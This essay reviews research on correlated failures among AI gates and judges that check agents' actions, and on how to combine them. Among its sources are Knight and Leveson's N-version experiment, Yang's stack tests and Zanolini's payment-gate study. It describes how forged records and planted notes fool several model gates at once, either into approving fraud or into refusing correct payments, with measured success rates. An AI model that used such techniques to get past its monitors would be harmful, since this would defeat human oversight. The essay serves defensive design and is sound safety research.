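Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. On both test sets, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the researchers concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend.

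Errors in the answer key could produce part of this pattern. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so these models appear to share a mistake. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, and errors in the key account for a larger share of the mistakes counted against them. The trend is therefore good evidence that accurate models disagree with the key on the same questions, but somewhat weaker evidence that they make the same real mistakes.

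### From exam questions to gates

Exams also include wrong answers designed to be tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was especially tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally likely, which exaggerates how much the models have in common.

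Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. Some wrong answers attract models in general, and to correct for this, they used the other 36 models to estimate the strength of that attraction on each question for each pair. Pairs still shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, with an average score of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The general appeal of some wrong answers therefore explains only part of the overlap.

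If a gate can only answer "safe" or "dangerous", there is only one wrong answer for each action. Two gates that both misjudge an action therefore always give the same answer, so the 60% figure from Helm has no equivalent here. The relevant measure is how often both models misjudge the same action, which depends on how hard the action is to judge as well as on how the models were trained. Both gates may approve a dangerous action that is hard to recognise, even if they share no training data. Shared errors weaken the protection equally whatever their cause, but using a model from a different developer will not help with an action that is hard for every model to judge.

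The multiple-choice format can also hide shared ignorance. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the answer options. All the models failed the same ten questions (12.7%) without the options, but at least one model answered each question correctly when the options were included. When dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one is likely to be right by luck or elimination. A gate chooses between only two answers, but if it overlooks a danger, it approves the action rather than guessing, and so will any other gate that overlooks the same danger.

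A gate's misses and false blocks also have very different consequences. Most actions are harmless, so a similarity score calculated over ordinary traffic may mainly reflect shared false blocks. Whatever the score, two gates could miss the same dangerous actions or different ones. A developer who wants to measure shared misses has to calculate the overlap on dangerous actions alone.

Studies of safety judgements have mixed results. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found high disagreement between judges on the same output. The judges were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly agreed when classifying 15,822 responses. Their chance-corrected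 agreement on whether a response was unsafe was 0.787, which works out to the same verdict on about 89% of responses. The study calls the second judge independent and treats the agreement as a sign that its conclusions do not depend on the choice of judge. That inference is reasonable, but two judges with the same blind spot would also agree, so the figure is only weak evidence that they were right.

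### What current models have in common

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared its choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test for AI judges, the models were about 92% accurate and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

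These averages imply that when one of the three is wrong on a safety pair, another is wrong too about 72% of the time, compared with 29% if their errors were independent. On RewardBench, the figures are about 60% and 8%.

As in Goel's older data, the more capable judges shared more of their errors, though not in every case. On RewardBench, the errors of five small open-weight judges had an average correlation of only 0.20. On the safety pairs, the average was 0.29, only slightly below the 0.32 for three Gemini judges. Hossain and colleagues tested whether training on preference data was one possible cause of shared errors. When they trained three small models on such data, the models' errors became slightly less correlated.

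Wrong labels could inflate these numbers considerably. Suppose two judges make independent errors and each disagrees with the labels on 8% of pairs. If 4% of the labels are wrong, the judges' disagreements with the labels will have a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of labels barely changed their results, but they report this for the weaker open-weight judges, which make so many errors that a few wrong labels have little effect. The low accuracy on the safety pairs also suggests that many of those labels are debatable.

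Hossain and colleagues used the second version of RewardBench, for which language models, including GPT-4o and Claude, supplied some of the labels. Testing similar models against those labels is circular, so *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the first version instead. On that version, the errors of nine somewhat older judges still had an average correlation of 0.44. The strong overlap therefore does not depend on labels written by models, though the exact figure for current models is uncertain.

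In Kohli's main test, nine judges from seven model families decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had been labelled by 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, and estimated that it accounted for only 7% of the amount by which the panel fell short of independent judges. With a finer measure, and across three datasets, difficulty accounted for between 13% and 34%. Items can be hard for models without being hard for people, so the true share may be higher.

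### Does another developer's model help?

Several studies from 2026 compare models from the same family with models from different families. One of them, *SynthAVE*, used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops.

| Average correlation between errors | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed exam questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
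| Kohli, relations between statements | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges on RewardBench | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Choosing models from different families usually lowers the correlation between their mistakes, but most of the correlation remains. Models from different families can also be more correlated than models from the same family. In Kohli's main test, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Among the open-weight judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, same-family pairs were less correlated than other pairs on RewardBench but more correlated on another dataset.

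The larger gain seems to come from not using the same model twice. In one of Chen's tests, repeated answers from a single model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. Even using different models from the same developer can help. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models understand a teammate who has received a hint in the card game Hanabi. Four different Claude models reading the same transcript jointly misread the teammate 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Claude Opus, although the mixed group was less accurate overall.

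Which company built a model is therefore at best a rough guide to whether it will make the same mistakes as another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence. It cites a study of AI-written software in which combining models made failures less correlated but gave less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts.

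Tieman and Markou propose choosing models by comparing their ordinary writing. They run two models' responses through a compression program, which saves more space when the texts have patterns in common, and then adjust for how often each character occurs. Beyond the number expected by chance, the least similar pairs shared about half as many wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Comparing the responses' meanings did not predict shared errors in the same way. They have not tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system safer.

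Errors are least correlated between a strong model and a weak one. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight judges on RewardBench. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on the benchmark, and from 67.3% to 71.3% on its safety pairs. But the low correlation overstates how useful the small judges are. Based on the average accuracies, when one frontier judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 48% of the time and a small judge about 43% of the time. The small judge catches only slightly more of the first judge's errors than another frontier judge would, and it is wrong on about a third of all pairs.

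Results from majority voting do not apply directly to gates. Chen tested every group of three from 15 models and found that, on hard questions, a vote was on average ten points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. If either of two gates can block an action, a weaker gate cannot overrule a stronger one's block, but its mistakes add false blocks.

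People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labellers provided as much information as four to six independent people, while the nine models provided as much as about two independent judges. The human estimate assumes that the labellers are interchangeable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar contrast in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the people and the models may have faced quite different questions.

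## How much does a second gate add when failures are correlated?

Suppose two gates each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and an action runs only if both let it through. If the gates fail independently, 1% of dangerous actions will get past, but more will if the gates tend to miss the same ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent.

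If the two gates' failures aren't independent, we can learn very little from their separate miss rates about how often both miss the same action. Suppose each gate misses 100 out of 1,000 dangerous actions. If both miss the same 100, the second gate adds nothing and 10% of the actions still get through, whereas none get through if the gates have no misses in common. Testing each gate separately can't show which case is closer to the truth.

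### Why hard items break the multiplication

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what to expect when failures are correlated. They were studying a question NASA faced, whether several teams could make software more reliable by writing separate versions of the same program. Their result applies equally to gates, with misses in place of program failures.

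Imagine all the gates that developers might build for a job, and pick one at random. The probability that it misses a particular dangerous item *x* is that item's difficulty, θ(*x*). The average miss rate is the mean difficulty of all dangerous items, E[θ]. Now pick another gate at random, without regard to the first. For any single item, the two gates fail independently, so both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Across all items, the joint miss rate is the average of these squares:

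joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two gates' miss rates gives the squared average but leaves out Var(θ), the variance in difficulty from item to item. This variance is zero if all items are equally hard and positive otherwise, so multiplying the miss rates almost always underestimates how often both gates miss.

Suppose two gates each miss half of the items in the hardest fifth, independently of each other, and catch everything else. Each gate then misses 10% of all items, and both miss a quarter of the hard items, which is 5% of the total. Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives only 1%. The other four percentage points are the variance in the probability of a miss across items. Any item the first gate misses must be in the hard fifth, so the second gate has a 50% chance of missing it rather than 10%.

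The error from assuming independence grows when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five such programs would make failures about 100 times rarer, compared with more than 100,000 times rarer if the programs failed independently.

Gates can miss the same hard items even if they share no code or training data. A shared lineage can make this worse because an item's difficulty depends on how developers build the gates, as *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out. If every candidate gate is a fine-tuned copy of one model, an item that this model misreads may have a difficulty close to 1, even if other models would rarely misread it.

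Each additional gate of the same kind helps less. In the hard-fifth example, three gates jointly miss 2.5% of items and four miss 1.25%, compared with 0.1% and 0.01% if the rates multiplied. If some items fool every available gate, adding gates never brings the joint miss rate below the share of those items. *SAGE* (2026) proves a similar limit for layered safeguards with a common cause of failure.

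The formula also assumes that items arrive in their usual proportions. An attacker who sends only items from the hard fifth will get past a single gate half the time and past both gates a quarter of the time.

### Gates with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both gates come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams build with different methods. If gates of type A and type B find different items difficult, the formula becomes:

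joint miss rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if items that are hard for one type tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose type A misses half of all destructive commands, type B misses half of all leaks, and neither misses anything else. If destructive commands and leaks each make up a fifth of the dangerous items, each gate misses 10%, but no item gets past both. The product of the two miss rates is 1%, and a covariance of −1 percentage point cancels it.

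Littlewood and colleagues write that there was no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, and they expect the correlation to be positive in most cases. But they conclude from the model that if two ways of building a gate are equally good, using one of each should work better than using either one twice.

The condition that the gates are equally good matters. In the hard-fifth example, adding another gate of the same type cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5%. Adding a gate that misses a random 60% of everything cuts it only to 6%, even though its errors are independent of the first gate's.

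Both formulas give averages over many possible pairs. Two particular gates from the hard-fifth example could miss the same half of the hard items, for a joint miss rate of 10%, or opposite halves, for a rate of zero. A developer who has already chosen two gates therefore has to test them on the same dangerous items to find their joint miss rate.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs in the wing flap controls of an Airbus airliner and in Swedish railway signals. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

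Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on another million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), there would have been only about 127 such cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the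 programs used.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the technique, and three former students argued that the experiment's problem was too small, its programming process too casual and its testing inadequate. In UCLA's own study of six programs, researchers had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

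Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no evidence that UCLA had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which again found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in its analysis. Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on whether failures were independent, but nobody had tested in a controlled comparison whether a stricter process would reduce the overlap.

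Testing may even increase the proportion of faults that different versions of a program share, by removing the faults that are easiest to find. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. The same could happen to two gates if their developers train them on the same collection of attacks, since both would still be weak against attacks missing from it.

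Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundancy is useless. Majority voting among groups of three programs from their experiment cut the average failure rate to about a tenth of that of a single program. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They obtained 48 acceptable programs using five agent systems and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in programs from several agent systems and in all three languages.

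Majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for much of this improvement. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting works well against faults that only one program has, but groups usually failed when two of their three programs had the same fault.

### Two AI judges, or a judge and a list of patterns

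In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often gates that check agents' actions miss the same ones. Of 560 actions that a gate should block, a judge based on Claude Haiku and another based on Claude Opus each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. The actual rate was 5.2%, almost the same as in the hard-fifth example.

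Yang also tested a gate made of ordinary code, which compares each action with 174 text patterns. It missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, more than either judge. But the list and the Opus judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. The list added more to the Opus judge than the other judge did because it mostly missed different actions.

To compare such results, Yang calculates how many independent gates a combination is equivalent to:

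equivalent gates = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the gates' separate miss rates. Two gates that each miss 10% of cases, and both miss the same 5%, are equivalent to ln(0.05) / ln(0.1), or about 1.3, independent gates. In Yang's tests, pairs of AI judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent gates, and the pattern list plus one judge to 1.8 to 2.1.

The difference was still large with several judges already in place. Three Claude judges together failed to stop 32 of the 560 actions. Adding a GPT-5.5 judge stopped 13 of these, while adding the pattern list instead stopped 28.

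Improving one gate does not necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added patterns for cloud services to the list, its own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But for every group of three judges, the new patterns caught nothing that the judges and the old list had let through, so measuring the list alone would have overstated the benefit to the whole system.

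The list's good performance depends on familiar material. Its developers tuned it on one part of the test set and patched it after seeing another. On the remaining part, which covers cloud services and other subjects the list was not designed for, it missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. Yang also stresses that the tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the gates. The tests showed no sign of correlation between the list and the judges, but they did not establish that the two are independent.

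### A person as the second gate

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, each shown one clearly dangerous command, allows the same calculation for auto mode and a human reviewer.

| | Testers rejected | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands. They both missed 110, about 10 more out of a possible 16, since auto mode missed only 116 in total. The testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. If the misses were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

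Human review therefore added very little. Auto mode alone missed 116 commands, and adding the testers as a second gate would have reduced that to 110. Correlation explains only a small part of this. Even if their misses had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught only about 16 of the 116, because they caught so few commands overall. A reviewer who independently caught 80% of dangerous commands would have left about 23.

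By contrast, adding auto mode to human review cuts misses from 910 to 110. How much a gate adds depends on which gates are already in place, so its miss rate alone is not enough to determine its value.

A high score on Yang's measure doesn't always mean that the second gate adds much. Auto mode and the testers score 1.92 equivalent gates, where the ideal is 2, but they would have scored 1.88 even if the testers had caught nothing that auto mode missed. Yang reports this minimum alongside each result because it rises when one gate is much worse than the other.

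The combined figures also assume that the testers would have behaved the same way with auto mode running. People who know that a classifier checks every command might pay less attention or look more closely at the few commands it sends them.

### Either gate may block, or both must agree

So far, either gate has been able to block an action. A dangerous action then gets through only if both gates miss it, but either gate can block a harmless one by mistake. If both gates must agree to block an action, false blocks become rarer and misses more common.

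Let *a* and *b* be the two gates' miss rates and *j* the rate at which both miss the same harmful action. If either gate can block an action alone, the combined miss rate is *j*. If both must agree to block, it is *a* + *b* − *j*. Let *c* and *d* be the gates' false-block rates and *k* the rate at which both block the same harmless action. The combined false-block rate is *c* + *d* − *k* if either gate can block alone and *k* if both must agree.

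The table applies these formulas to two gates that each miss 10% of dangerous actions and block 5% of harmless ones.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may block: misses | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Either may block: false blocks | 9.75% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Both must agree: misses | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Both must agree: false blocks | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |

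Correlation reduces both the benefit and the drawback of either rule. When the gates make all the same errors, the choice of rule doesn't matter, because the pair behaves like a single gate.

Two judges' misses may be more or less correlated than their false blocks, so a developer has to measure both. In Yang's tests, the Haiku judge blocked 18 of 379 harmless actions and the Opus judge blocked 16. If either judge could block an action, the pair would block between 18 and 34 harmless actions, depending on how many both judges blocked. The pair would miss 29 dangerous actions, compared with 59 for each judge alone. Lowering a single judge's threshold would also reduce misses at the expense of more false blocks, so a second judge is worth paying for only if the pair misses fewer dangerous actions for the same number of false blocks.

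Auto mode's classifier blocks a command only if both of its stages agree. If the tester study had applied the same rule, so that auto mode needed a tester's agreement to block a command, 916 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have got through.

Safety engineers often let either of two systems stop a process when stopping is safe. Littlewood and colleagues describe a nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. In the Swedish railway system that Knight and Leveson mention, the signals turn red if the two programs disagree. Stopping a coding agent is usually safe too, but frequent interruptions may lead users to turn the gates off. With more than two gates, a good rule must specify more than how many have to agree, because, as Zanolini argues, it also matters which gates can be fooled together.

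A developer can also refer disagreements to a person, but counting every referral as a catch can make a gate look much better than it is. Yang's GPT-5.5 judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches, but 9.8% if they counted as misses. The true figure depends on how often the person stops the action, and the tester study suggests that people may rarely do so.

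## What happens when several gates read the same evidence?

In Zanolini's invoice example, three strong models amount to a single check because they all read the same forged invoice, and adding more readers would not help. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proves that if the number of approvals needed stays the same, adding voters never increases the number of separate faults it takes to expose a vote to failure. The paper also simulates a vote that needs two approvals out of three. Three different models that shared corrupted evidence approved bad actions 96.8% of the time, while three copies of one model with separate evidence did so 6.7% of the time. These figures follow from failure rates that He and Yu programmed in, and the comparison leaves out any fault that copies of a model would share, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how real models behave.

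Accountants' standard defence against false invoices is the three-way match. An organisation compares the supplier's invoice with its own purchase order and its own report of what it received (Averkamp, *What is the three-way match?*). To pass, a forged invoice has to agree with two documents that the organisation prepared itself. According to its *Commercial Payment Vouchers and Supporting Documentation* (2022), the US Department of Defense normally requires the same three kinds of document before paying a contractor, and staff must follow up on any that are missing.

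Zanolini doesn't claim to have originated this principle, but found that designs for AI monitors rarely use it. These designs usually show every monitor the same record of the agent's work, then combine the scores or count the votes. AI gates also have a weakness that the three-way match wasn't designed to handle. A note planted in the right place can make a model refuse a correct payment, even though the note doesn't change whether the purchase order matches the invoice.

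### Two lists of failures

Zanolini's fault model lists every set of gates that a single attack can fool into approving a bad action, and separately lists every set that a single attack can fool into blocking a good one. The lists are separate because an attack that gets bad actions approved may not work for getting good ones blocked. Listing sets of possible failures comes from distributed computing, where engineers list the machines that may fail together instead of assuming that any group of a given size might.

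A rule for combining approvals is safe if it never lets a bad action run, and live if it never blocks a good one. One attack might stop a set of gates from approving a good action, and another might make a set of gates approve a bad one. A rule can be both safe and live only if no two such sets, one of each kind, together include every gate. If two sets do, the first attack leaves only gates in the second set to approve the good action, and the second attack can make those same gates approve a bad action. The system receives identical approvals in both cases, so it must either block the good action or run the bad one.

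In this example, three gates check a payment, one against the supplier's invoice, one against the company's own vendor record and one against the supplier's web portal. The attacker can either forge one of these records or plant one note that makes every language model approve the payment. The note has no effect on a rule engine, which is ordinary code that compares fields such as the account number. In one version, a language model checks the invoice and rule engines check the other two records. In the other, language models check the invoice and the portal, and a rule engine checks the vendor record. The table shows how many gates approve the payment in each case.

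| Attack | One model, two rule engines | Two models, one rule engine |
|---|---|---|
| Forged record supports a fraud | 1 | 1 |
| Forged record contradicts a correct payment | 2 | 2 |
| Planted note argues against a correct payment | 2 | 1 |

With two rule engines, requiring two approvals stops the fraud and lets both correct payments through. With only one rule engine, the note leaves that engine as the only gate approving a correct payment, and a forged vendor record could make it the only gate approving a fraud. If its approval alone is enough, the fraud goes through. If it isn't, anyone who can plant the note can stop correct payments. The developer has to choose the rule before knowing which attack will come, so this is a problem even if the two attacks never happen at the same time.

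### Twelve gates and three records

To find out which sets belong on each list, Zanolini tested four small open models: Llama from Meta, Ministral from Mistral AI, Qwen from Alibaba and Gemma from Google. Each model checked payments to fictional suppliers against one record at a time (the invoice, the vendor record or the portal), which made twelve gates. Every gate also read the user's request, the payment details and a free-text justification from the agent. Some attacks replaced facts in a record, and others planted a note in a record or in the justification. Zanolini counted a gate as fooled by an attack if the gate gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments.

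Zanolini pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting the data. A pilot with 2,200 items used the older theory, in which a single list covers both kinds of error. No rule was both safe and live on that list, but the two kinds of error looked so different that Zanolini decided to separate them. Because this idea came from the pilot's results, testing it required new data, so Zanolini pre-registered a confirmation study with new payments and new attacks. All twelve gates judged each of its 6,560 items, which were payments with or without an attack.

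Gates that read the same record tended to wrongly approve the same payments. The largest groups that an attack fooled into approving fraud were the four gates that read the invoice, the four that read the vendor record and the four that read the portal. In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud items, any gates that wrongly approved had all read the same record. The rank correlation between two gates sharing a record and wrongly approving the same payments was 0.77. For sharing a model family it was −0.21, so a shared family did not explain these joint failures, although it does make ordinary errors more alike.

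Part of this result comes from the design. A forged invoice reached only the four gates that read invoices, so it could not fool the other eight. Zanolini still had to test whether all four models would accept a forgery, and whether a note in the justification, which all twelve gates read, could get them to approve a fraud. All four accepted forgeries, but the notes hardly worked. While preparing the attacks, Zanolini found no note that made its target approve more than 8.3% of frauds.

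This may have a lot to do with the gates' instructions, which told each gate to compare the payment with its record field by field. Under an earlier version without that step, the Llama gate on the vendor record approved 6 of 20 frauds that involved no attack on the gates. Zanolini changed the instructions before collecting any attack data and acknowledges that the change plausibly produced the clean pattern. An attacker might more easily get gates with vaguer instructions to approve a fraud, and their wrongful approvals would then spread from one source to another.

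Wrongful blocking did spread, with notes in the justification making as many as ten of the twelve gates refuse correct payments, regardless of which record the gates read. How well a note worked depended mainly on the model. Of 38 notes aimed at one or two model families, all made Ministral refuse at least half of the payments, while 17 did so with Qwen, 9 with Llama and none with Gemma, the smallest of the four. When Zanolini hid the justification, much as Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its classifier, the rate of wrongful refusals fell to within five percentage points of the normal error rate for every note.

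Models that share evidence can also decline to give a verdict on the same claims when nobody is attacking them. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten models judged factual claims from identical packets of evidence. For 26 of 215 claims, at least seven models declined to give a verdict, even though those claims had definite reference answers. If the packet was inadequate, an eleventh model with the same packet would probably have declined too.

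### Counting sources instead of votes

If an attacker can fool gates into approving fraud only through a shared record, a simple rule is enough for safety. A payment goes through only if the gates that approve it have read at least two different sources. Zanolini compared this rule with several ways of counting votes, using attacks that had not been used to set up the rules.

| Rule for twelve gates | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
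|---|---|---|
| Approvals from two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by each gate's accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Any five approvals | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (seven approvals) | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All twelve approvals | 0.0% | 99.3% |

A plain count of approvals cannot protect against both kinds of attack. One forged record can produce four wrongful approvals, so a safe count has to require at least five. But one note can remove ten approvals from a correct payment, leaving only two, which is too few to pass. Weighting the votes helps because it gives less influence to the gates that are most easily fooled. However, the weights are based on past attacks, and a new note may fool gates that resisted earlier ones. The two-source rule does not require an estimate of which gates are easily fooled.

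Nearly all the payments behind these figures were under attack, so 0.9% is not a forecast for ordinary business. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The main comparison gave a gap of 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 9.8. For each of four model families, Zanolini also set up the rules without the notes aimed at that family, then tested them on those notes. The two-source rule was still better for all four, by 3.6 to 5.3 points, but for three of them the gap was smaller than the five points Zanolini had set in advance as practically important.

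The rule's main weakness is that a forged record plus one unrelated mistake is enough to let a fraud through. After a forgery fools the readers of one record, eight gates remain on the other two. If each of them independently approved 1% of frauds by mistake, at least one would do so about 7.7% of the time. The gates in the study made far fewer stray mistakes, but each added reader still raises the chance that an accidental approval will complete a fraud, even as it makes correct payments harder to block. Zanolini also tried a stricter rule, under which at least two approvals must remain after discounting any single record. It let no frauds through in the test but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

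### A gate that no note can persuade

The study's worst-case test failed. One note caused ten of the twelve gates to refuse at least half of the correct payments. The other two, one Qwen and one Gemma, both read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make them approve a fraud. Therefore, as in the three-gate case with one rule engine, no rule based on these twelve gates can be both safe and live against every attack in the study. Zanolini reports this as a negative result, having committed in advance to do so.

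The failure removes the guarantee, but the two-source rule still did fairly well. Several of the ten gates refused only slightly more than half of the payments, so many payments still got some approvals. Zanolini also simulated an attacker who knows the rule and picks the most damaging of the study's 84 attacks. This attacker could block 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and all of them under a majority vote. No fraud got through under any of the three rules.

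Zanolini had also pre-registered a version of the test with a thirteenth gate, a rule engine that checks the payment against the vendor record. The damaging note doesn't affect the engine, so a correct payment gets approvals from the engine and from the two gates reading the invoice. Those approvals count as two sources, so the payment goes through. With the engine included, the condition for a safe and live rule held for every attack in the study. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. The engine helps less in a majority vote, because the persuaded models can outvote it.

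A rule engine treats a forged record as genuine, so an attacker who forges the vendor record and persuades every model on the same payment could still block it. Zanolini calculates that a system needs three gates that cannot be persuaded, on three independent records, to withstand one forgery combined with any amount of persuasion. Two gates would then still approve the payment. Zanolini concedes that for payments like those in the study, three rule engines would be enough without any language model. But only one of the three sources was a table of fields. The invoice was an e-mail and the portal was a web page, so something has to read them before code can compare the amounts.

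*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for language models that investigate possible cyberattacks using the verdicts of several detection tools. When three tools were corrupted, every unprotected model's accuracy fell to 13% or lower. The defence compares the tools' combined verdict with a score that software calculates from raw data the tools cannot influence, and examines disagreements more closely.

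### What stronger models change

Zanolini ran the same kind of test on larger models but did not pre-register this part, so it is weaker evidence than the confirmation study. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. Each judged 340 items from the pilot against each of the three records, for a total of 1,020 checks. Opus, Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same results on every check, failing whenever the record contained forged facts and at no other time. Argon's results differed from theirs on one check. Greater ability gave no protection against a forged record, since a model with nothing else to compare the record with cannot detect the false facts in it.

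Resistance to planted notes varied much more. The notes had no effect on Opus, Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only one worked on Argon. DeepSeek refused 45% of the correct payments that notes in the justification argued against, a rate similar to those of the small models. Zanolini wrote all these notes for the small models, so the closed models faced an easier test than an attacker would give them. In a further test with notes tailored to Opus, Opus approved none of 640 frauds and refused 11 of 640 correct payments.

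The unexpected cause of those 11 refusals was a line in the invoice that gave no instruction but looked like a trace of tampering. Opus took it as a reason for suspicion. In a follow-up, Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained this line, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. Opus was also the only one of the four that reasoned at length about these payments, so the difference may come from the reasoning rather than the model. Being suspicious of such an invoice is hardly a fault, but it gives an attacker another way to hold up payments.

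Counting sources limits the damage from this kind of caution because the caution affects only the gates that read the suspicious document. Suppose a rule engine checks the vendor record, one model reads the invoice, and another reads the portal. Each model independently refuses 30% of correct payments because its document looks tampered with. The two-source rule lets 91% of correct payments through, since approval from the engine and either model is enough. Requiring all three approvals lets only 49% through.

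With the strongest models, however, the two-source rule was no better than a majority vote. When Zanolini combined gates based on Opus and Astra, both methods made no errors on the test attacks, because no note could reduce the number of approvals. With three DeepSeek gates, one on each record, neither method worked well, and both blocked 34.5% of correct payments. All three gates read the same justification and tended to obey the same notes. The two-source rule therefore has a clear advantage mainly when only some of a system's gates can be persuaded.

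### How many independent sources exist?

Each payment in Zanolini's study came with three independent records, any one of which was enough to check the account and the amount. Zanolini, working alone on one synthetic task, expects the approach to work for other actions that records can confirm, such as refunds, access grants and changes of address. It works less well where only one record exists, or where competent reviewers may disagree, such as over whether an e-mail is appropriate.

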